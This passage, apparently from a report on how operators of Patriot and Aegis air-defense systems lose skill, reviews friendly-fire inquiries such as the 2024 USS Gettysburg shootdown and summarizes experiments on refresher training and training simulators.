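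He publishes no figures for how long a tactical control officer typically serves or how often a crew changes members. Such figures would show how much of a battery's skill loss comes from departures. If five of a battery's ten qualified operators left in a year and novices replaced them, the battery would lose half its trained operators without anyone forgetting anything. Refresher training for the remaining five would leave most of the problem in place.

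Turnover also breaks up the habits that crew members develop together, though units may be able to compensate for some of that. Hawley and Mares cite Army aviation research in which training in crew coordination worked as well as keeping the same aircrews together. They suggest that Patriot units that can't keep crews intact could combine this training with intensive individual preparation. Aviators usually arrive with considerable individual skill, however, so the approach might work less well for crews still learning the console.

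Turnover and skill decay can also worsen each other. An officer who leaves the console for a staff post and later returns as a battalion tactical director may have gone two years without practice, though the unit's records would still list the officer as experienced. Serious skill decay could plausibly arise this way in Patriot units, but none of the laboratory's published work studies these returning officers separately.

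### What changed after 2003

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army also added more oversight to the chain of people who approve an engagement, and included events like those of 2003 in training. Engineers replaced the improvised use of standby with a control setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents any missile from launching unless an operator explicitly consents.

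Weapon Safe would have made the tactical director's order harmless, because bringing a launcher to ready would not have caused it to fire. But as in semi-automatic mode, a slow operator now delays the shot even against a real missile. Crews therefore still have to judge a track within seconds, and the setting protects friendly aircraft only if the operator does more than approve whatever the computer proposes.

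Training changed less. Hawley judged in 2017 that most revisions were additions to older courses, that courses and unit training were not substantially longer, and that the Army had not adopted the new approaches researchers recommended. Units could acquire stand-alone training equipment after the laboratory ran a demonstration with an operational Patriot unit, but Armed Forces Journal reports little follow-up on changing how instructors used it. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in software tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met unfamiliar situations.

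He had come to think that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably is in many respects unreasonable, and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for the job. If he is right, longer courses and more practice for Patriot crews would reduce mistaken shots but not eliminate them. He still favors a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm operators trying to control each engagement.

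### Evidence of skill decay

*An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014), an Army study of how the service decides what to train, sorts the causes of Patriot judgment errors into three groups: too little operator expertise, skill decay, and poor crew coordination. There is much less evidence for skill decay than for the other two, which observers had seen directly.

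Cobb and colleagues cite a 2006 report by Hawley and Mares, which argues that soldiers lose skill as they come to rely on automation. That argument draws on the psychologist Gary Klein, who warned that automation can disable the expertise of skilled operators, slow people's learning so much that they never develop expertise, and reinforce habits that get in the way later. Only the first of these effects is a loss of existing skill, and the second would produce the weak crews of 2003 without any forgetting.

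The other source is *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* (Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Pentagon of how training keeps up with new equipment. Cobb and colleagues quote its prediction that Patriot operators' performance will "diminish quickly after a period of nonuse". The prediction comes from applying a skill-retention model by the Army researchers Hagman and Rose to a description of the original Patriot engagement task. It resembles the ten-question forecast of how long soldiers remember a task, and has the same limits. Nobody tested a Patriot operator, and the original task differs from the supervisory job that crews now do. Together, these reports provide a reasonable argument and a reasonable forecast, but neither is based on measured skill loss.

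A few observations from units fit skill decay better. The Patriot battalion in the training comparison describes air-battle skills as "highly perishable" in its certification program. Its trainers had presumably seen soldiers' skills decline, but no scores support the description. Hawley and Mares recommend that new soldiers review the basics if more than about a month passes between finishing their individual course and starting crew training.

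They also report that soldiers finishing the Patriot operator course supposedly met the Table IV standard, the last of the basic tables, but trainers in the units generally thought new arrivals did not. The soldiers might have lost skills during the move, or the school might have passed people who never met the standard. Tests at graduation and on arrival would distinguish between these explanations, as they did for Chaparral crewmen sent to Germany, whose scores did not fall.

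The same question arises with more experienced crews. Patriot units can train at a facility that simulates the wider network of headquarters and other units involved in an engagement. According to Armed Forces Journal, staff there frequently remarked that visiting crews needed extensive remedial training before they could use its advanced features. The crews had presumably passed earlier certification steps, so some may have lost skills they once had. Hawley thinks their home units had not prepared them properly, particularly in the middle stages of training. His experience with the 2005–06 test unit supports that explanation, but the facility's staff had no earlier scores to rule out skill decay.

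The Army had little reason to collect such scores. Hawley and his colleagues reviewed about 20 years of human-factors reports on Patriot and found no discussion of supervisory control or inadequate training. Testers treated soldier performance as a support issue, separate from system performance, and often relied on questionnaires. Operators who don't know what a new function requires can't report that they do it badly. Developers had assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's classification errors, but no test checked whether they could. Evaluators could demand a plan to fix a hardware fault, but they had no such power over the commands responsible for training.

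Later Army research has also treated the problem mainly as one of inexperience. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop module that introduces less experienced air defenders to the reasoning experts use in engagement decisions. The module could also help veterans whose skills have decayed, though they are not its intended users.

### Combat in 2025 and 2026

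The defense of Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar may be a counterexample to the idea that Patriot crews are too inexpert for the job. Iran fired ballistic missiles at the base on 23 June 2025. Three days later, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that about 44 US soldiers had defended it alongside Qatari Patriot crews, in what he believed was the largest single Patriot engagement in US military history. The oldest of the US soldiers was a 28-year-old captain. President Trump said the defenders had shot down 13 of 14 missiles, and the Pentagon later confirmed that one had hit the base.

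If skill decay or poor training had left Patriot crews generally helpless, a young crew should have struggled more under its first heavy attack. The engagement suggests that crews can run the system well under pressure, keep enough launchers working and follow a plan, but it was a much easier test of their judgment. The crews had warning, the tracks were real missiles, and Qatar had closed its airspace, so there were probably far fewer friendly aircraft nearby than usual. Trusting the computer was the right decision in those conditions, and an operator who had completely forgotten how to stop a mistaken engagement could have performed just as well.

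Patriot engagements in the 2026 fighting with Iran are hard to interpret for the same reason. A high interception rate would mostly reflect how well the missiles, radar and crews work against real targets. A single friendly-fire incident would not establish skill decay either, since it could have as many other causes as the loss of the Tornado did. Crews who fought repeated attacks would also have had more recent practice than the crews of 2003, though mostly in letting the system fire.

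Investigators could settle more about skill decay if they always recorded when each operator last practiced holding fire on a false track, how the operator scored then and at the end of initial training, and how long the crew had worked together.

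## What inquiries and combat records show about Aegis crews

The Navy has investigated two Aegis cruisers that mistakenly fired on aircraft, USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024. Both engagements were manual, with sailors deciding what the aircraft was and the captain ordering the missile fired. Both Patriot shots of 2003, by contrast, began with a false label from the computer.

### USS Vincennes and the research that followed

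On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

A Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty into USS Vincennes' 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing, but sailors in the combat information center told the captain it was descending toward the ship. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the sailors' reading of their displays. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. Skill decay is a poor explanation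 for the misreading, because these operators checked aircraft altitudes on every watch.

The Navy then paid for a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which ran through much of the 1990s. Cannon-Bowers and Salas gathered its results in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998). As part of the program's work on expertise, *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) reconstructed how officers in Aegis combat information centers had handled tense incidents. The officers seldom compared possible responses. They mostly tried to work out what kind of situation they faced, usually by matching it to one they already knew, and the response followed from that. An officer who has seen few situations therefore has little to match against, and one who has just fought off a missile raid may match the next unknown track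 to a missile.

Another strand dealt with how teams adapt. *Adaptive Team Coordination* (Entin and Serfaty, 1999) describes training naval teams to notice rising stress and change how they communicated, for instance by passing on information before anyone asked for it. In simulated missions, these teams did better than teams without the training. The program also taught crews to review how well they exchanged information, spoke on the circuits, backed one another up and took the initiative during exercises. These experiments mostly tested teams soon after training, so they don't show how fast a crew loses the habit of speaking up.

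### Gettysburg before the shooting

In 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was the air defense commander for the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which deployed that September. Gettysburg was responsible for telling friend from enemy in the air around the whole group. The Navy had recently modernized the cruiser and installed the latest version of Aegis, according to American Homefront Project (2025).

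The cruiser and the carrier had little practice together. A shortage of refueling ships on the East Coast cut their planned 10-day group sail to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the ships had to complete each event and move on, with no time to find out what didn't work and try something else. Once deployed, they spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart, Marine Corps Times reports. They operated together on seven of the 45 days before the shooting. Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before it fired.

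Three systems that could have helped the crew identify friendly aircraft were also unreliable, with known problems when the ship deployed, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power research center. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded query that only friendly aircraft can answer correctly. Link 16 is a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities. Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one picture.

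### The night of 21 December

The cruiser Gettysburg fired its missiles at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December, early on the 22nd in the Red Sea. The trouble began hours earlier, with the plan for the strike group's first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen. Gettysburg took no part in the planning. The carrier's air wing gave an air-defense briefing that the air and missile defense commander had not fully approved, and the briefing did not reach every unit. Sailors on Gettysburg's watch did not understand when the strike would happen or how the jets would return.

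The strike launched around 5 p.m., and Link 16 went down an hour later and stayed down until just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

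As the jets headed back to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. A new watch was taking over in the combat information center. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to land its helicopter, and the group's airborne radar plane was having radar trouble. Two F/A-18F Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's displays as unknown, and the watch team mistook them for cruise missiles.

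Gettysburg's first missile destroyed a Super Hornet that had been refueling other jets. The jet's two crew members watched the missile climb, thinking it was meant for a drone, and ejected when it turned toward them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another Super Hornet. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had taken for a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire.

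Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. That was a lot to expect, because he would have had only about a minute between the launches to recognize the mistake and get an order through. An Army board expected something similar of the Patriot tactical director in 2003, and Hawley called it hindsight. The five-minute silence is harder to excuse, because the cruiser was still tracking a third jet.

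### A safeguard that failed silently

The investigators blamed the captain most. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", although they accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

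The sailors relied on technology partly because they lacked information. News of the IFF system's faults had not traveled properly up the chain of command, so those on watch did not know that it had failed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. An aircraft that does not answer an IFF query looks suspicious if the equipment is working, but the missing reply is no evidence of a threat if the equipment is broken. An operator who doesn't know about the fault can't tell the difference. The 747 pilots in Casner's experiment faced a similar problem when their instruments gave false readings without an alarm.

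Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. The essay relies on unnamed sources and appeared months before the Navy released its report. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically queries a target before any shot and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. He says that some replies got stuck in the ship's command software that night, and that the software had other serious faults, which the Navy had not disclosed to the crew.

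Eyer also describes three people who could have prevented the shot. One operator on the cruiser received a friendly reply from the jet, but the ship then shut off part of its radar for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, someone labeled it an incoming missile. A second operator recognized the aircraft from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the report got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, at least one person said over the radio that the jet was friendly but did not persist.

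The Navy's report supports Eyer's account of the identification faults, the reduced radar coverage and the lack of challenge. His account of individual operators is less certain. If it is right, the person who pressed the button believed the system worked and acted reasonably. Eyer writes that the Navy's engineers had known about that software fault since 2021. An operator who had learned about it in training might have spoken up. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in the same position. The Army knew that their computer could misclassify tracks but had not taught them this.

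### How much of this was lost skill?

The Navy expects sailors to give "forceful backup", which means challenging a senior person who is about to make a mistake and persisting until someone responds. The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not provide this backup "as expected, trained on, and certified". That wording is the best evidence for skill decay in the case because it implies that the crew had once shown it could provide such backup.

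| Contributing factor | What investigators and others reported | Could it be skill decay? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty IFF, Link 16 and CEC | Repeated failures in the weeks before the shooting | No, this was equipment |
| Ignorance of the faults | The watch did not know that IFF was down | Unlikely, because nobody had told them |
| Poor coordination with the carrier | A two-day group sail, then seven days together out of 45 | Partly, but much of the training never took place |
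| No forceful backup | The crew had certified in it but did not use it | Possibly |
| Fatigue and a change of watch | Physical and mental strain may have dulled the watch's understanding | No, because rest restores performance |

But a crew can pass certification without being proficient if the standard is low. Eyer writes that Gettysburg passed its pre-deployment training with a performance that would have failed in the 2000s. He argues that the Navy deployed the ship anyway because it has too few cruisers to hold one back. If he is right, the crew never had much of the skill to lose. The investigators' phrase "deficient unit and force watchstander proficiency" could describe either skills the crew had lost or skills it had never learned. The Navy redacted much of the report and has not published any scores that would show which it was.

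Skills had time to decay somewhat, since the shooting came about three months after the deployment began. Tatel's line for physical skills predicts a loss of about half a standard deviation over that time, but nobody has established a comparable figure for crew coordination. A loss of that size could make a sailor hesitate before contradicting the captain. It is less likely to explain why so many people, on two ships, failed to convey the same message.

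The missed training probably mattered more than skill decay, because the crew had barely worked with an air wing and had little skill to lose. Experienced sailors may also have struggled with a newly installed version of Aegis because their habits came from older software, though the public accounts do not mention this.

It is hard to tell how much fatigue contributed. The investigators wrote of "physiological and psychological factors", and Business Insider, in an article reposted by Ubiratã Online, says that crew fatigue may have played a role. The firmest finding about fatigue in the Navy's December 2025 reports is about a different accident, in May 2025, when the carrier's gear for stopping landing jets failed after tired sailors had cut corners on maintenance. A Navy official told reporters that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled, but that figure covers the whole fleet and does not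 show how tired the cruiser's watch was.

The mistake required both the equipment faults and the crew's silence. Working identification systems would probably have marked the jets as friendly before anyone had to speak up. Even with the systems broken, the crew could have stopped the shot by challenging the captain, if the investigators are right that it had the information and time. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed, which conflicts with its own description of the IFF malfunction. After the incident, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

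Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, said he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group's equipment and proficiency. That may explain how the problem escaped notice, since the faulty systems and the missed exercises could each have looked tolerable on their own.

### Fourteen months of combat in the Red Sea

Gettysburg's failure came late in a campaign that had otherwise gone well for Aegis crews. On 19 October 2023, the destroyer USS Carney shot down four cruise missiles and 15 drones launched from Yemen in about ten hours, according to the Navy's later count. Carney's crew had counted 51 engagements by the end of the deployment. Few sailors in the fleet had fired at a real missile before that autumn.

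Houthi forces tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shooting, according to a chart in the investigation. More than 30 US surface warships took part in the fighting. In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, said ships had fired nearly 400 munitions over 15 months. These included 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 longer-range SM-6s and 160 rounds from five-inch guns. No Houthi missile or drone had hit a US warship.

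The munitions count can't be used to calculate a success rate, because a crew may fire two missiles or several gun rounds at one target. If McLane's total includes the two missiles that the cruiser Gettysburg mistakenly fired at friendly jets, those were about 1 percent of the SM-2 and SM-6 missiles fired. Hawley's 18 percent for Patriot in 2003 is not directly comparable, because he counted engagements instead of missiles.

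This record shows that crews can fight well without having fired in combat before, but these crews had practiced. Navy ships train and exercise before they deploy, and fleet commanders certify them at the end of that cycle. Carney left Florida about three weeks before its first engagement, so its crew had probably last practiced air defense weeks or a few months earlier. Ships that stayed in the Red Sea then got regular practice from Houthi attacks. The campaign therefore tested recently trained crews far more than crews who had gone a year without a serious drill, and its successes are weak evidence about how fast unused skills fade.

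As at Al Udeid, shooting at real missiles tested a different skill from holding fire on a friendly jet. Houthi fire sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide (Fortune, 2024), which favors trusting the display. Weeks of correct shots could strengthen a crew's readiness to fire while giving it little practice at questioning the display's labels. Gettysburg had been shooting down missiles and drones shortly before it fired on the jets.

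The published counts do not separate automatic engagements from manual ones. An Aegis ship can run anything from a manual shot to one that a doctrine statement triggers without further orders, and Navy accounts usually include the weapon and the target but not the mode. One of the clearer cases came in January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile about a mile away with Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and fire at a target by itself once the crew has enabled it. That success is better evidence of the gun's performance and the crew's decision to switch it on than of anyone's skill at the moment of firing. If many of the other engagements also ran automatically, the record is weaker evidence of crew skill than it seems.

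Crews later in the campaign also had help that earlier crews lacked. Ships sent recordings of their engagements ashore, where specialists studied them and sent back advice on tactics and radar settings. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that at a naval conference in January 2025, Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer, committed the service to learning from the Gettysburg shooting as well. By December, the Navy had begun 15 training initiatives, led by its center for surface warfare tactics, and had created an Office of Warfighting Advantage to incorporate lessons from mishaps into training. The officer who oversaw the Gettysburg investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

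These changes were sensible, but they make the campaign harder to use as evidence on skill decay. If ships performed better in 2025 than in 2023, the cause could be better software, better advice, more practice, or a mix.

### Failures get inquiries, and successes seldom do

The Navy produced a 152-page report on Gettysburg but has published nothing comparable on ships that handled similar nights without hitting a friendly aircraft. This is selection bias, because the cases studied closely were chosen for how they ended. An inquiry can find missed training, broken equipment and a quiet crew on a ship that made a terrible mistake, but it can't show how common those conditions were on ships that didn't.

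A Navy officer told The War Zone that the interoperability problem behind the IFF fault "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Other ships had the fault and did not shoot down their own jets, so it may have been necessary for Gettysburg's mistake but was not sufficient. Someone who read only the cruiser's report could easily overrate the fault's importance.

The same could be true of weak backup on the watch. Suppose one ship out of 30 fired on friendly jets, and an inquiry found that its crew had stopped challenging the captain. If 12 of the 30 crews had stopped doing so, weak backup would look dangerous, though a single incident would prove little. If 28 had, the finding would explain almost nothing, because nearly every ship that avoided the mistake had the same weakness. An inquiry into only the ship that fired would have the same findings in both cases.

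Vincennes is a partial exception, because its crew can be compared with that of USS Sides. The captain of Sides watched the same airliner and reached a different conclusion, so the mistake was not inevitable given the evidence available in the strait. However, Sides was not in the gunfight, so its calmer crew is an imperfect control.

Crew errors can also go unreported when no aircraft is lost. The public first heard that Gettysburg had hit one jet. The near miss on a second and the targeting of a third came out in full only because the Navy investigated the hit on the first. If the first missile had missed and the others had never left the ship, there might have been no public report. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired on a US MQ-9 drone, but the missiles failed to reach it because of a technical malfunction, according to the Business Insider article. A tally of aircraft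 lost to friendly fire would leave out that crew's mistake.

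## Experiments on refresher training and simulators

The Navy made so many changes at once after the Gettysburg shooting that, if its crews improve, it will be hard to tell which change helped. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving similar people different kinds of practice and testing them all after a period without practice. Most of the tasks they use are simpler than air defense, but the results can help a battery or ship decide how to use its limited practice time.

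### More practice at the start, or a refresher later

A battery with an extra half hour for each operator could use it for overlearning, by continuing to drill the console steps on the day the operator first gets them right. It could instead save the time for refresher training some weeks later, after the operator has begun to forget.

Schendel and Hagman (1980), in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over Prolonged Retention Intervals*, compared extra initial practice with later refresher training. They taught 38 Army reservists to take apart and reassemble a machine gun, scoring 35 separate steps. The soldiers worked from memory, as an operator stopping an engagement must. Everyone practiced until they completed the task once without an error, which took about 30 minutes. One group stopped there. An overlearning group immediately made the same number of attempts again, which took another 15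 to 20 minutes. A refresher group made its extra attempts four weeks later. After eight weeks, the researchers tested everyone and retrained them until they got every step right.

| Group | Extra practice | Average errors on first attempt at eight weeks | Average attempts needed to get it right again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra practice | None | 6.21 | 2.43 |
| Overlearning | Same day | 2.20 | 1.90 |
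| Refresher | Four weeks later | 2.67 | 1.58 |

The overlearning group made 65 percent fewer errors than the soldiers with no extra practice, and the refresher group made 57 percent fewer. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. Schendel and Hagman conclude that the amount of practice matters far more than its schedule. They suggest that units could hold half as many refresher sessions and do twice the practice in each, at least for tasks that are not dangerous or tiring.

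That advice has a further advantage for crews who might have to act at any time. A crew that depends on a scheduled refresher is at its worst just before the session. When the refresher group returned at four weeks, it made 5.25 errors on its first attempt, almost as many as the soldiers without extra practice made at eight weeks. The overlearning group performed better after eight weeks than the refresher group had after four.

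The comparison was uneven, however. The refresher soldiers had last practiced four weeks before the final test and the overlearning soldiers eight weeks before it, so overlearning might have come out ahead if the waits had been the same. But the refresher was also weak, because soldiers received no new demonstration and stopped after a fixed number of attempts, when only five of the 12 were working without errors. Most units would have continued the practice. The groups were also small, with 10 to 14 soldiers each in the main analysis, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

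Overlearning also made the soldiers faster. Their average time fell from 190 seconds on their first perfect attempt to 152 seconds on their last extra attempt, although most were no longer making errors. An instructor who counted only errors would have seen no reason to continue, but an operator in automatic mode needs the extra speed.

Before the final test, the researchers asked each soldier how many attempts it would take to get the task right again. The average guess was accurate, but individual guesses had almost no relationship to the number of attempts each soldier needed (a correlation of 0.08). Most needed only one or two attempts, so there was little room for large errors. Even so, a commander who asks operators whether they feel rusty should not put much weight on the answers.

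CNA proposed overlearning, memory aids, and planning for extra on-the-job training to help sailors who forget parts of their initial course before they use them in the fleet. Overlearning fits the console steps well because they are the same each time. It is harder to apply to the judgment that comes before them, since repeating one correct decision teaches an operator only how to handle that track.

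People who have already had a lot of training may gain less from a refresher. Gawron describes a tracking experiment in which rehearsing the whole task helped people who had trained for up to five days but made no difference to those who had trained for ten. If console work follows the same pattern, a battery with few simulator hours should give most of them to its newest operators. But tracking is a continuous skill, and such skills last well without practice, so veterans may still need refreshers on emergency steps they rarely use. Gawron also cites a 1962 experiment by Naylor, Briggs and Reed, who found that the organization of a procedure mattered more when people had less training. A hold-fire sequence with an obvious order would therefore help novices most.

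These effects are harder to measure in working units. In *Training and Retention of Armor Machinegun Tasks*, Army researchers evaluated changes to how soldiers were trained on a tank commander's machine gun. Unscheduled retraining between the course and the test obscured the results, and the researchers concluded that effective practice outside a course can overshadow improvements to the course itself. The same problem arises when comparing two Patriot batteries, because a sergeant's informal, unrecorded drills could make more difference than the official program.

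### How far apart to space the sessions

Psychologists have mostly studied the timing of practice using words and facts. In *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (2006), Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues pooled 317 experiments in which people studied something more than once and later tried to recall it. People who had a break between study periods, even a short one, recalled 47.3 percent of the material on average, compared with 36.7 percent for people who studied for the same total time without a break. The results favored the break in 259 of 271 comparisons.

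The best gap between sessions grows with the time people need to remember the material. For tests two to 28 days after the last session, lengthening the gap by one day raised recall by about 10 percentage points. For tests a month or more later, lengthening it by two to 28 days raised recall by 9 points, but adding 29 to 84 days gave no benefit. An operator who has to remember identification rules through a six-month deployment should therefore review them days or weeks after first learning them, and probably not the next morning or three months later. This is a rough guide, because only 23 of the 539 comparisons covered a month or more.

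The rule also comes from studies of recall, and an override takes more than recall. Cepeda and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Donovan and Radosevich in which longer gaps brought smaller benefits for skills such as typing, gymnastics and playing music. In a 1996 review by Moss, more than 80 percent of studies of verbal learning and motor skills showed a benefit from spacing, but only a third of studies of intellectual skills such as calculation did. Deciding whether a track is really a missile looks more like calculation than like memorizing a list, so a battery can't assume that spacing will improve its crews' judgment.

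The experiments closest to military work had conflicting results. In Arthur and Day's naval warfare game, players retained more when they spread their practice out. In the machine-gun experiment, soldiers who spread their practice over a month did no better than those who did it all in a day. The game is the better guide to air defense because it required players to manage several forces at once. But it tested the spacing of initial training, and a refresher months later might work differently.

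Spacing experiments can also exaggerate the effect of timing. If people repeat a task until they get it right, those who return after a longer gap have forgotten more and need more attempts. They then score better partly because they have practiced more. Schendel and Hagman avoided this by fixing the number of extra attempts. A battery that trains to a standard may welcome the added practice, but should expect longer sessions if it holds fewer of them.

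### What a refresher has to contain

A unit that can't get simulator time may turn to written tests, briefings or reading. In *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), Kluge and Frank compared four kinds of refresher training in two experiments, each with 68 people who had learned to start up a simulated industrial plant.

In one experiment, people either practiced the start-up again as a refresher or had to demonstrate the skill. Both methods maintained the skill, although demonstrating it took more mental effort. In the other experiment, people either rehearsed the procedure symbolically, without operating the plant, or took a test of their knowledge of it. Both groups retained their knowledge, but their skill decayed moderately.

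An operator may therefore recite the steps for holding fire correctly and still fumble them at the console. Patriot soldiers who study on their own during deployments are probably maintaining their knowledge of the system more than their ability to use that knowledge. Likewise, a written test can show that someone has forgotten a rule, but a good score doesn't establish that the person could carry out the procedure in time.

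Kluge and Frank describe their refreshers as cheap and easy to use, so a battery could reasonably combine regular quizzes on how the system classifies tracks with less frequent hands-on drills. But starting up a plant mostly involves following a known procedure, and the experiments don't show whether either kind of refresher would preserve the ability to recognize that the computer is wrong.

Ruhr University Bochum (2022) summarizes a wider review of how people retain complex cognitive skills. Marina Klostermann, one of the researchers, says feedback during initial training helps, as does gaze guiding, which directs learners' attention to important information. Even minor refreshers had some effect. People with greater ability, motivation and experience were more likely to keep a skill and apply it to new situations. But if gaze guiding always points air-defense operators to the suspicious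 track, they may not learn to find it themselves, much as the colonoscopy doctors may have learned to wait for the software's mark.

### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Thomas Graves and colleagues describe a program that the Army Research Institute built to train judgment. They interviewed 55 trainers and leaders at the Army's air-defense school and in units. They concluded that most training emphasized technical knowledge of the system, and that experts often developed their judgment over a whole career.

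The program runs on an ordinary computer and presents a fictional war in the southeastern United States. Users see a series of still radar pictures. One page shows the information an operator would normally collect through several switches and tabs, organized by mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time. The user chooses what to do, or ranks the best three responses, and selects the facts that influenced the choice. The five modules increase in difficulty. The early ones give feedback after each decision. In the advanced ones, poor choices lead toward a disaster, and the user gets a chance to reconsider.

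Many of these problems have no single correct answer, so the program compares each user with a panel of four Patriot specialists. For a ranking question, it calculates:

score = sum of (user's rank − experts' rank)² over all the options

A score of zero means complete agreement. In the researchers' example, the experts rank three of five options, and the two they leave out count as fourth. A user who agrees on the top two options but picks a different third scores 2. A user who leaves out the experts' top two choices scores 24 out of a maximum of 26. The program labels a user's answers "similar" to the experts' if the score is below 20 percent of the maximum, "related" from 20 to 49 percent, and "dissimilar" at 50 percent or more.

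This method gives people useful feedback on ambiguous problems, but it measures agreement with four experts. Some soldiers argued with the experts' reasoning, and one pointed out that the procedures in their own battery would have led to different answers. Two became visibly frustrated, particularly after giving low priority to a swarm of attack drones that the experts considered urgent. Graves and colleagues think an instructor could turn such disagreements into a useful discussion.

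Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, took part in a test of the program. Thirteen were tactical control assistants, and four were warrant officers. No commissioned officers took part, although lieutenants usually serve as tactical control officers. The training took one session, which lasted two hours and 13 minutes on average. Average scores fell from 76 percent on the beginner module to 64 percent on the intermediate one and between 42 and 53 percent on the advanced ones. Those scores don't measure learning, because the later modules were harder and offered less help.

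The main evidence of improvement is the soldiers' own assessment of their skills. They rated themselves from 0 (no experience) to 7 (able to train others) in 11 areas, and the ratings rose significantly in six. The table shows four of the 11 areas.

| Skill | Average rating before | Average rating after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting work and task priorities | 3.94 | 4.89 | Yes |
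| Anticipating the intent of a track or hostile formation | 4.44 | 5.22 | Yes |
| Countering an erroneous classification | 3.72 | 4.33 | No, narrowly |
| Countering a coordinated attack on the battery | 3.00 | 3.50 | No |

Crews in 2003 needed to counter erroneous classifications, so the result for that skill is disappointing, but with so few soldiers it doesn't prove that the program failed to help. The soldiers also gave both ratings after the training, and people who have just spent two hours on a course may underrate their earlier ability.

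Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the program improves decisions in real operations. The study had no comparison group and did not retest the soldiers later, so it gives no evidence on skill decay. It does show that unclassified software can present Patriot problems that working operators find difficult and realistic; 18 of the 20 found them realistic. The researchers recommend spreading the modules over several sessions, with discussion in between.

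### Deliberate practice with a Patriot unit

The Army Research Laboratory tried a more intensive method called deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat tasks from the job while an expert watches, explains mistakes and lets them try again. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley describes a demonstration that his team ran with the Air Defense School. They provided training equipment, prototype lessons and experienced operators as instructors, and soldiers from an operational Patriot unit took the course.

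The team wanted to find out what such training would look like, how well it would work and how people would receive it. Hawley reports positive results on all three, but he gives no scores, number of participants or comparison with ordinary training. His team had also argued for the method before testing it. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the Army can deliver such training to a working unit, but much weaker evidence that it produces better crews.

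It also combined new equipment, new lessons and expert instructors, so the results can't establish which of them mattered. Hawley considers the teaching method the most important, citing more than 50 years of military research in which instructional design often mattered more than the equipment or the simulator's realism. In Grimsley's 1969 experiment on a missile launch station, soldiers who learned on an unpowered station lost about as much skill as those who learned on a working one, which is consistent with Hawley's view.

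### Feedback and the three-use rule

Expert feedback is the most expensive part of deliberate practice, but Hawley and Mares argue that little learning happens without it. They say trainees should learn from a review why their performance was right or wrong, then immediately retry whatever went badly.

When a crew overrides the system, its reasons matter a great deal. Suppose a simulated friendly jet appears as a missile, and the crew holds fire only because the officer can't reach battalion and doesn't know what to do. The jet survives, so this would count as a success under a simple score. An instructor who had listened to the crew would know that nobody checked the track's speed or height, and that the same hesitation would have let a real missile through. Without a review, the crew may learn that hesitating is the right response.

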